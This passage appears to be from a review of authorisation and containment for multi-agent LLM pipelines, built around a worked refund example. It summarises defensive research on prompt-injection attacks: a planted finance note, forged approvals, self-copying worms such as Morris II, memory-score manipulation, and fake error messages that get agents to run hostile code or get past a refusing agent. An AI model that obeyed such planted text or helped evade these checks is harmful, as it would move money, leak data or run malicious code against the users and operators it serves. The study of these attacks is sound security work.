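An agent can use token exchange to narrow authority by requesting a smaller scope, but the standard doesn't require this. Under the standard, the earlier actors in the record are also "informational only", and services must not use them in access decisions. The payments agent may consider that the account agent is calling, but not that the chain began with an agent that reads strangers' email.

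Exchanging one token for another doesn't create a lasting link between them. If the shop cancels the account agent's token, a token obtained in exchange for it may remain valid, so a delegate can keep working after the agent that started it has stopped.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note from February 2026, argues that a correctly signed token can describe a delegation chain that never happened, because the server checks each token on its own when it combines them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each actor sign its own step. This would make the chain much harder to fake, but the draft explicitly excludes "application payload safety or business authorization policy". A fraudulent desk refund could therefore carry valid signatures at every step, because the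 triage agent and the account agent did handle the request.

With narrowing, the account agent would pass on permission for only one refund of at most £40, for the lamp, to the original card. Kasselman and colleagues recommend *transaction tokens*, which come close to this. A token can include the amount, and nobody can change that amount or use the token for another transaction. But if the account agent already treats £400 for the desk as approved by finance, the token will protect that £400 payment from tampering.

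Narrow tokens require more requests to the authorisation server, and perhaps more approvals. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes requesting all the permissions a workflow needs at once, so that people don't have to approve every step. However, unless something later narrows the combined permission, an attacker who takes over any agent holding it gains every permission the workflow needs.

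### What a requester may do and what it may cause

A simple rule for narrowing is that nobody in a chain may have more authority than the person who started it. Gallo writes the authority at step $i$ as a set $C_i$ of permitted operations on particular resources, and requires

$$C_n \subseteq C_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq C_0,$$

where $C_0$ is the authority behind the original request. Each step must also show that it follows from the one before, so that an agent can't bring in authority from an unrelated request. The next section covers ways to enforce and test such limits.

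Gallo defines $C_0$ as what the requester is entitled to *cause*, including actions the requester can't perform directly. A customer who bought a lamp that qualifies for a refund is entitled to cause a £40 payment, even though only the shop can make it through its payment provider. If $C_0$ contained only what the customer can do directly, the rule would prevent any later agent from paying the refund.

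Gallo uses the distinction to separate three cases:

- The compiler writes its statistics file. This is the compiler's own business, so the user's authority doesn't matter.
- A payment service moves money because a user was entitled to have the payment made. This is legitimate delegation, although the user has no direct authority over the banking system.
- The compiler overwrites the billing file because a user named it. The user was not entitled to cause this, so the compiler is a confused deputy.

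A system that tracked the origin of the fake finance note would treat it as part of the customer's request and refuse the desk refund, because the customer isn't authorized to trigger that refund.

Tenet's firewall attack is a less clear-cut example. If a user asks an agent only to review a log, changing a DNS record is outside the request. If they ask it to review the log and fix any problems, the change may be within $C_0$, in which case the rule won't stop it.

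Gallo also proves that a system can't combine three properties: access checks that ignore where a request came from, agents that hold authority of their own, and protection against confused deputies. Suppose the payments agent receives two requests to refund the same desk. One began with a manager who is authorized to approve it, and the other with the attacker's email. The agent holds the same credential both times. A check based only on the credential and the operation must give the same answer to both requests, so it either blocks the manager's refund or allows the attacker's.

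This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, agents like the payments agent need some authority of their own, so a shop that wants protection has to give its access checks information about where each request began.

Gallo's paper leaves the difficult engineering to others. It assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next, but doesn't specify how to produce it. Someone also has to write the rule that translates "this customer may cause a refund for the lamp" into an instruction that the payment provider accepts, and a rule that permits too much would defeat the scheme. Gallo also concedes that a manipulated agent might present an action as its own idea and so escape the requester's limits.

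That last weakness matters for event-driven agents because an event often has two origins. The shop wrote the standing workflow, and a stranger sent the email that started it. If the software treats the workflow as the only origin, every refund appears to have the shop's full authority behind it. As with the compiler, authority comes from two sources and nothing records which one applies.

### Default settings in four frameworks

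In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examine how much protection common agent software provides by default. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes and ask whether the agent can still be kept within its delegated authority. Both work at VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap in the default protection.

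They consider four threats: the confused deputy, an attacker stealing a token and using it elsewhere, planted text leading an agent to acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need, and an attacker taking over a sub-agent that has more authority than its job requires. From these they derive eight requirements, shown here with examples from the refund pipeline.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
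| Authority traceable to a person | The shop can find out who authorised the pipeline to pay refunds |
| Narrower authority at each delegation | The payments agent can refund the lamp but not the desk |
| Sender-bound credentials | A token copied from a log doesn't work for the thief |
| Short-lived credentials | The token expires soon after the refund |
| Automatic replacement of keys | An old stolen key stops working |
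| Prompt cancellation | When the shop cancels the account agent's authority, its pending refunds stop |
| Tamper-evident records | An auditor can connect each refund to the agents that handled it |
| Decisions outside the model | Ordinary code decides whether the payment may go ahead |

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a system to represent common practice. It gave one broad bearer token to every agent and tool, and left the model to decide what to do. All four attacks succeeded, which was bound to happen because the researchers had left out all eight protections.

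The study then covered three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only the LangGraph result comes from running the product.

| Software | Method | Threats prevented by default | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None | None |
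| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Token theft, in part | Short-lived credentials; several others in part |

In the LangGraph test, a script replaced the model and requested tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran them. No default check blocked the requests, but the test does not measure how often a real model would make them. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own checks, but those who rely on the defaults get no protection of this kind.

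MCP does better because each token specifies the server it is for, so it won't work at another. But MCP doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. The partial ratings are rough, since the paper rates MCP as partly supporting key replacement and token cancellation in one place and as supporting neither in another. MCP servers may also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers, which found that over 40% offered tools without authentication.

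Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between the agents and their tools. For each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that covers only the delegated task and works only for the receiving agent. In their tests, the broker stoped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the main burden would be running the system. As they expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. They wrote both the broker and the attacks, used no live model, and have not released the code.

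One experiment used 2,000 randomly generated delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions to measure how much damage a compromised sub-agent could do. With a shared credential, the sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions every time, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The ratio between those numbers, 5,400 to 1, is almost no guide to real systems because the researchers chose both numbers. The 8,100 is the number of actions in the environment they built, and the 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they delegated. With 810 actions and the same tasks, the ratio would have been 540 to 1, but the broker would have worked exactly as well. Dantuluri and Sundi instead emphasise that, with narrowed tokens, the number of reachable actions depends on the task and doesn't grow as the company adds tools.

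Counting actions also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. The desk refund counts as one action but is worth £400. If the fake finance note leads the account agent to delegate that refund, and the account agent's own token covers refunds in general, the broker will issue a narrow, short-lived, sender-bound token for the wrong payment. The broker limits an attacker to the delegated task, but the shop still needs to check that the task is legitimate.

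### What protocols and draft standards provide

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other, work on shared tasks and exchange information without seeing each other's internal workings. It leaves identity to existing web security, and a 2025 version handled identity information in the web connection that carries the agents' messages, not in the messages themselves. The receiving agent can then identify the caller, but it can't tell from the message what the caller was allowed to request.

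An A2A agent can also pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. The request passes back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY, the specification explicitly leaves undefined what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If a manager in the refund pipeline approves "the refund", the protocol doesn't establish whether that means the lamp, the desk or every refund that day.

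A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the missing parts. It has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under a new name. The new version shows how to combine existing standards for identity, tokens and record-keeping, but leaves each operator to decide how to translate tasks into permissions and what format to use for access policies. It says that clicking "approve" in an agent's own interface isn't enough, because the authorisation server has to make the final decision. It also says that asking a person partway through a task may need further design work.

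Individual authors have submitted drafts on narrower problems. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom, which existing standards don't define across different kinds of token. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes audit records that connect a user's intention with the delegations and actions that followed. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to support delegation through more than one agent. These are proposals that their authors may change or abandon.

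Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed nine existing standards and token designs and found that none met all eight requirements. The parts exist separately, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to issue a short-lived token with narrower authority at each delegation, bind it to the receiving agent and enforce its limits outside the model.

A company that controls all its agents can build this without waiting for a standard. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. One organisation can impose rules on its own agents, but several organisations need an agreement, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The refund shop can require narrow tokens between its triage, account and payments agents, but at the payment provider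 it depends on what that company offers. If the provider issues only one key, valid for every refund, the shop has to keep the key away from the payments agent and put its own check between them.

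## Authorisation enforced outside the model

A check between the payments agent and the payment provider is a *policy enforcement point*, ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action. The model can propose any call, but the tool runs only if the call complies with the operator's policy.

An operator could put the same rule in the prompt, for example "only refund orders that qualify". *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model would then have to enforce its own limits while reading the untrusted text. Code outside the model checks only the proposed call, such as a £400 refund for the desk, whatever the email says.

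The agent must have no route to the tool that bypasses the authorisation check. Surapani and colleagues apply the old security principle of *complete mediation*, checking every action when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The agent must also be unable to change the policy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) rules out any policy element that comes from a model's output, even one written before the agent is deployed. If the account agent could add bank accounts to the list of approved refund destinations, planted text could make it add an attacker's account, and the check would then approve the payment.

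### Allowing a tool is not allowing every call

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In one test on a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The call came from a fixed output standing in for a compromised model. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts.

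Authorisation checks have to be exact. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above a ceiling, but it let through a payment whose amount was "not a number" (NaN), a special value in programming languages that is never greater than anything. ScopeGate now accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the permitted range.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared four enforcement points on the same 33 attack variants.

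| What the code checks | Variants it let through |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on a list | 27 |
| The tool and its inputs, with simple tests | 18 |
| The tool and its inputs, with tests designed to catch disguises | 6 |
| Whether the call belongs to this task, and whether it would send confidential data out | 1 |

The disguises included an extra recipient in a list and a web address that resembled an approved one. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the strictest check with two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the check let an attack through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Both models are much weaker than current ones, but that matters less here than in most tests because an enforcement point has to work even when the model is completely fooled.

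### Narrowing a scope over two hops

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends the check from a single agent to a chain of them. Each agent has a scope

$$S = (R, A, D, X),$$

where $R$ is the set of resources it may use, $A$ the types of action it may take, $D$ the classes of data it may handle, and $X$ the combinations of actions that it may not perform in one session. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents combines the delegator's scope with the scope that the operator has set for the delegate's role:

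$$R' = R \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad A' = A \cap A_{\text{role}}$$

$$D' = D \cap D_{\text{role}}, \qquad X' = X \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

The primes mark the delegate's new scope. The delegate gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and must obey every prohibition that appears in either.

In the refund pipeline, the chain has to begin with the shop's refund workflow. If it began with the triage agent, which can't open customer records or move money, intersecting the scopes along the chain would leave the payments agent unable to pay anything. The triage agent only reports what kind of request has arrived.

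Suppose ordinary code then finds the customer's two orders and applies the refund policy. Only the lamp qualifies for a refund, so the starting scope includes the lamp payment but not the desk payment. The first hop goes from the workflow to the account agent, and the second goes from the account agent to the payments agent.

| Scope | Resources | Actions | Data classes | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
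| Refund workflow, this case | Lamp record, desk record, lamp payment, customer's mailbox | Read, refund, notify | Order, contact | Read + send outside |
| Account agent's role | All order records, all payments | Read, refund | Order, contact | Read + send outside |
| Account agent after hop 1 | Lamp record, desk record, lamp payment | Read, refund | Order, contact | Read + send outside |
| Payments agent's role | All payments | Refund | Order | Refund + change payment details |
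| Payments agent after hop 2 | Lamp payment | Refund | Order | Both pairs |

For resources, the second hop works out as

$$\{\text{lamp record, desk record, lamp payment}\} \cap \{\text{all payments}\} = \{\text{lamp payment}\}.$$

The table lists records and payments separately because a scope permits every listed action on every listed resource. If "the desk" were a single resource, a scope that listed it with both reading and issuing refunds would allow a refund for it.

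The payments agent's role covers every payment the shop has taken, but in this case it can refund only the lamp. The fake finance note can't add the desk, because no agent can widen the scope it receives. This protection depends on the shop applying its refund policy in code at the start. If the shop left that judgement to the account agent, the starting scope would have to include both payments, and the calculation would allow the £400 refund.

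The scope doesn't limit the refund amount either. Muruaga leaves it to other software to check the values in a call, so the shop would also need something like ScopeGate's ceiling to stop a £4,000 refund for a £40 lamp.

### Why reach cannot grow along the chain

Muruaga also limits how much damage an agent can do before it has to stop. The operator gives each resource a score, $\text{blast}(r)$, between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people and systems are affected, 40% how hard the effect is to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72.

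Each agent has a budget ceiling $\beta_i$ and a running total $c_i$ of what has already been spent. Its reach is the set of resources that are within its scope and that it can still afford:

$$\text{Reach}_i = R_i \cap \{r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_i - c_i\}$$

The proof that a delegate never has more reach than its delegator takes five steps:

1. The delegate's resources are an intersection with the delegator's, so each of them also belongs to the delegator.
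2. The delegate's ceiling is no higher than the delegator's.
3. The delegate inherits the delegator's spending, so its running total is no lower.
4. By steps 2 and 3, the delegate has no more budget left than the delegator. Anything it can afford, the delegator can afford too.
5. Every resource within the delegate's reach is in its scope and affordable. By steps 1 and 4, the same is true for the delegator.

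The argument applies again at the next hop, and so on to the end of the chain.

The proof fails without step 3. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.6, which leaves 0.4. Muruaga's default setting lowers the ceiling by 30% at each hop, so its delegate gets a ceiling of 0.7. If the delegate's total started at zero, it could use a resource that scores 0.5, which would put its delegator over the ceiling. A compromised agent could then get around its own ceiling by delegating to a new agent. With the 0.6 carried over, the delegate has only 0.1 left.

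The theorem compares each delegate with its delegator, so it doesn't limit what several delegates can do together. If an agent delegates to two others, each might spend the same remaining 0.1. A branching pipeline therefore needs a single counter that all its branches share.

### Forbidden combinations

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential records and to send email, but an agent that does both can leak the records. Checking each action separately misses this risk because both actions are permitted.

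Muruaga's enforcement point keeps a list of the action types used so far in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Once an agent has read a confidential record, it can't send anything outside. The rule also applies in reverse, so an agent that has sent something outside can't then read a confidential record. This is cruder than FIDES's data labels because it also blocks harmless messages, but it doesn't require the software to work out which data influenced which message.

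The rule would stop the refund pipeline from working if it were applied too broadly, because the account agent reads the customer's order and the notifier then writes to the customer, who is outside the shop. The table therefore has a separate action, "notify", which could send a fixed message to the address on file. "Send outside" covers every other message.

An attacker can try to get around a rule that forbids a pair of actions by adding a step. In one of Muruaga's tests, the agent reads a record, writes a copy elsewhere and then sends it through an internal channel. No two of these actions form a forbidden pair, but the software can also forbid longer sequences, and a rule against this one blocked the attack.

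Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome requires at least one forbidden pair of actions, no permitted sequence can produce such an outcome, because the software would have refused the second action in the pair. The proof assumes that the list of pairs is complete and that the software checks one action at a time. If one agent asks to read while another asks to send, simultaneous checks could both find an empty history and approve both actions.

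The history also covers only one session, which is a serious gap for event-driven agents because each event often starts a new session. An attacker could send one email that makes an agent copy a record into a shared file, then a second that makes another agent send the file out. Muruaga tested an attack split between sessions in this way, and the software allowed it.

### Tests with the attack call inserted

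Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 test instances drawn from several benchmarks, with some AgentDojo tasks included twice. In 609 of them, Muruaga inserted the benchmark's own attack call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. This measures which attack calls the enforcement point stops, regardless of how often a model would be tricked into making them.

| Type of attack | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
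|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The undefended rates are below 100% because some inserted calls ran before the conditions for the attack were in place.

With the authorisation checks in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points across 949 pairings of a task with an attack when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that runs at night. The completion rate for banking tasks fell the most, from 68.8% to 50.0% when nobody could approve actions. The checks added little computing time, since 99% of them took less than a quarter of a millisecond.

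Eighteen of the inserted attacks succeeded despite the checks. Fourteen had the same action type as the user's task. For example, the software classed both a requested change and a planted calendar entry as "write". The other four could delete files because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading followed by deleting.

Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, shows the same problem with coarse action types. Its attacks included tools called `DataExfiltrationTool` and `DataExportTool`. The classifier labelled them "write" instead of "send outside", so the rule against reading and then sending never applied to them.

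Muruaga also tested the checks on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent. The checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full policy, because they needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take.

In a comparison on AgentDojo, an earlier enforcement system called Progent, using manually written policies, also stopped every attack and completed about as many legitimate tasks. Since both systems stopped every attack, the result is probably due more to careful rules enforced outside the model than to this particular algebra. The algebra's main addition is its treatment of delegation, which behaved as predicted in 99 scenarios that Muruaga designed, with chains of two to eight hops.

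### A fooled reviewer and a blocked action

Many pipelines use one agent to review another's work. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often an attack defeats the reviewer and how often it leads to an unsafe action.

In their pipeline, a supervisor written in ordinary code passes each task along, a researcher gathers information, a validator decides whether to approve the task, and an executor can change a database of 1,000 email records. The team ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds.

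The executor can require a signed, single-use token that ties the approval to one task. It can also call a *policy oracle*, separate code that checks whether the policy permits the action, regardless of what the validator decided.

In the first attack, poisoned memory, a hostile routine replaced the validator and put a forged approval into the agents' shared state, so the attack bypassed the review every time by construction. All the unsafe actions ran without the checks, but none ran with both checks in place, even though the validator was equally compromised.

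Safin and colleagues then gave the attacker the signing key and tested each check alone, with one seed. The signed token blocked none of the unsafe actions, while the policy oracle blocked all of them. A signature shows who approved an action, not whether the action is allowed, so anyone with the key can approve anything. Signatures may still stop attackers who don't have the key, but this experiment didn't test that.

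The first policy copied the researchers' labels for safe and unsafe tasks, so it was almost certain to pass. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that didn't use the labels, and still no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies. An operator's first policy is unlikely to match the right answer on all 60 tasks, as theirs did.

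The second attack put a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. The validator approved no unsafe tasks, but the forgery led it to refuse 49.1% of the safe ones. Without the executor's checks, it refused 59.3%. The difference is probably due to chance, because those checks run only after the validator approves a task.

A forged approval can therefore cause harm even if no money is stolen. In the refund pipeline, someone who planted fake finance notes in shared documents could stop honest customers from getting their refunds, even though the attacker might not receive any money.

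Safin and colleagues reduced these refusals to 7.4% by adding a filter, another model call that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the document. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy oracle blocked them. The researchers think the validator had been reacting to an obvious forgery and was now judging the tasks themselves, sometimes wrongly. A subtler forgery might get past the filter more often.

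### AgentCap and Agent-ZTA

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an enforcement point that issues a separate short-lived token for each authorised tool call. Before issuing one, it checks that the agent has the permissions for any required earlier steps and that the new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination. It also checks where sensitive values came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in an email the agent has read, AgentCap refuses the payment, but it accepts a recipient named in the user's request. Muruaga's model doesn't check where values came from.

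When an agent delegates an AgentCap token, the action and resource stay exactly the same. The number of calls $b$ and the expiry time $e$ can't increase, and the number of further delegations allowed, $d$, must fall:

$$b' \le b, \qquad e' \le e, \qquad d' < d$$

AgentCap's rule on combining permissions may be weaker than Muruaga's. Muruaga's software logs every action type used in a session, while AgentCap only forbids an agent from holding two permissions at the same time. Under AgentCap, an agent might be able to read a record, wait for the read token to expire and then get permission to send.

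On AgentDojo, where the attacks were planted text instead of inserted calls, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks only needed the agent to give a harmful answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used values that the policy didn't protect, or came through fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. The researchers haven't yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

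AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal or other anomaly. After three anomalies, the score is $0.8 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.27$, and the agent loses all its permissions. This contains a compromised agent quickly, but strangers might exploit the rule in an event-driven system. Three emails that each make an agent propose a forbidden call could shut that agent down for every customer.

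Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, deal with an agent that turns out to be compromised after it has delegated. They distinguish the authority $D_i$ that an agent received from the authority $E_i(t)$ that it can use at time $t$, with

$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i.$$

Suppose a monitor reports, halfway through a refund case, that the account agent has followed instructions in planted text. The payments agent's credential is still valid and covers the refund, but under Agent-ZTA the shop's policy can block the refund while letting agents read the order. Similarly, a report about the payments agent can make the software reassess what the account agent may do in that case. Other customers' cases continue normally.

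A suspect branch can go into "jail", where it can perform only a few operations, such as reading diagnostic files. The software refuses an action if a required status report is missing or out of date.

Khan and Syed provide rules and worked examples but no experiment. Agent-ZTA also depends on another system to detect the compromise, and it can't reverse a payment already sent. Muruaga's limits and AgentCap's tokens work even if no one detects an attack, so it makes sense for an operator to start with those and add Agent-ZTA's rules if the operator has a reliable monitor.

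### Writing a correct policy

Code enforces a rule reliably even when the rule is wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for agents' tools, warns that a missing exception or an incomplete tool description can still lead to the wrong decision.

Having a model write the access rules is risky even when no one is attacking the model. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote each policy in a single attempt made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action. The files looked valid, so a syntax check would not have caught the mistakes. A typical error was to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

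*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses an example about deleting files to show that changes to a working policy can also go wrong. The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the desk and the lamp both qualify for a refund. The first permission allows one desk refund, the second allows one lamp refund, and the software uses the first permission that fits. To make the system more flexible, an employee then widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent refunds the lamp first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer refund the desk, because the remaining permission covers only the lamp. The agent could also use that remaining permission to refund the lamp a second time, which the original policy did not allow.

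Agenra includes a tool that checks whether existing workflows will still work after such a change. On 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it approved all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. But it can't alert an operator when the policy lacks a rule.

### Harm through permitted actions

Even a good policy permits some harmful actions. In simulation, the attacks that got past Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest check used permitted calls with bad content, such as a false report saved in the right place or a phishing link emailed to an approved recipient. Stricter checks on the recipient or file name wouldn't help, because those were correct.

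Information can also leak through permitted answers. Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data built an enforcement point that also filters what tools return before the model reads it. They tested it with four models in 3,621 trials on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. In the main comparison, the share of runs in which protected data leaked or a forbidden change went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, though some of the successes without the enforcement point had involved breaking the rules. In four answers, the agent worked out the exact protected value that the filter had withheld.

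Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that some leaks cannot be detected by any monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday if the appointment is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days, so either offer is acceptable on its own. But the choice of day depends on the reason for Monday's appointment, and a monitor can detect this only by comparing two runs that differ only in that reason. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes such comparisons.

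Other combinations are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 runs, a live agent made disclosures that were individually allowed but together went beyond what the user had agreed to. A guard that tracked the total stopped them all. For the scheduling leak, an operator who can't compare runs could forbid the assistant from sending anything after it reads the reasons for appointments, but this would also block many harmless meeting invitations.

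## How a compromise spreads through messages and shared state

Ordinary code can block a forbidden payment, but it has to let agents pass text to each other because that is how they share work. A compromised agent can therefore affect others without making a forbidden tool call. It can send a message that the receiving agent trusts, or write to shared state, such as a memory, file or cache, that something else reads in a later run.

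In the refund pipeline, the fake finance note spreads by message when the triage agent repeats it in a summary. Suppose the shop also lets the account agent keep notes on unusual cases. If the agent writes "finance pre-approves desk refunds" there, every later run that loads the notes starts with the attacker's claim, including runs for other customers. The attacker sent only one email, and deleting it doesn't remove the claim from the account agent's notes.

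*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes spread through shared state as three events in a fixed order. An agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file, software later loads the file into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action. Traditional access control treats writing as the main threat to a system's integrity and restricts reading mostly to protect secrets. With agents, reading also threatens integrity, because what a model reads can change what it does next.

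### Self-copying prompts in 2024

Early experiments tested whether planted text could make agents pass on copies of it, like a computer worm, with no further help from the attacker. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant that retrieves relevant emails from a user's old messages and gives them to a model when it drafts a new one. Their worm, Morris II, is an email containing text that gets the model to obey, along with instructions to copy the whole passage into the draft and add private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores the new message, and the cycle can repeat.

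The researchers tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, with 100 emails each. When the assistant gave the model 20 old emails, about one in five replies and expanded drafts carried the worm and also leaked information. The results depended heavily on whether the search found the hostile email. Even when the assistant retrieved 70% of a mailbox, it found a version that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time and one that opened with generic greetings only 19.5% of the time.

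In another test, the researchers always put the worm in the context and passed it along chains of 20 mailboxes. It kept copying itself and leaking data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th mailbox, after which the rate fell to between 40% and 80%. These were all laboratory tests, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study showed such a worm is feasible but did not observe one on public email systems.

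*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied spread inside a single application, where a document reader passes its work to agents such as a summariser and an editor. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 pairings of a user's request with an attack. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, self-copying prompts succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw all of it, because one failed copy stopped the spread. Instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Copying mattered less when the agents shared the full conversation, and it reduced success in data theft involving more than three agents, probably because they had to reproduce a long prompt as well as do the attacker's work.

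Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the prompt reached all 50 in about 11 turns. Its spread relied on manipulating the agents' memory system, in which a model scored each memory's importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted prompt an average score of 1.94, but gave it 10 when the prompt included a request for that score. Without the request, the agents stopped recalling the prompt and the infection died out after about three turns.

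Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks how similar a model's output is to its input, since a worm has to copy itself. It caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. Zha and Wang have since optimised planted text to survive summarising and rewording, which would probably make a similarity check less reliable. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Labelling alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%, but combining it with special symbols marking the text stopped every attack. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and Nasr and colleagues later broke similar marking defences with adaptive attacks.

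### A false report from a trusted agent

An agent can pass on an attack without obeying a planted instruction. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied systems in which an orchestrator (an agent or program) decides which agent acts next. In their simplest attack, a file contains a fake error message saying that the reader must run the file to open it. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator asks another agent to run the file. The file's hostile code then gives the attacker control of the computer.

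The researchers tested this and similar attacks on three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of both. They ran each variant ten times. With a malicious web page, the systems ran hostile code in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged over models, and in 100% of trials for one combination. Simple averages of the rates for individual models are somewhat higher, from about 49% to 77%. Conventional planted instructions succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

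GPT-4o never ran the hostile code when a user asked directly, but systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks. Testing each agent separately would therefore have missed the problem. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some with a comment warning not to execute it, and a third agent then executed it.

Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies that make an attacker's request look like another agent's status report. The refund pipeline could fail in the same way if a customer's attachment produced an apparent error such as "order system unavailable, approve manually" and the triage agent simply reported it.

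### Tests on agents in 2026

Results from 2026 vary widely. In a six-agent system, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured a 31% success rate for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks designed to cascade through the system. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found much less spread. In a group chat, one agent revealed a secret, but the other two did not repeat it. In a separate system with a root agent and sub-agents, one prompt failed in all five trials but worked in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. These samples are small, and the systems differ too much to compare directly.

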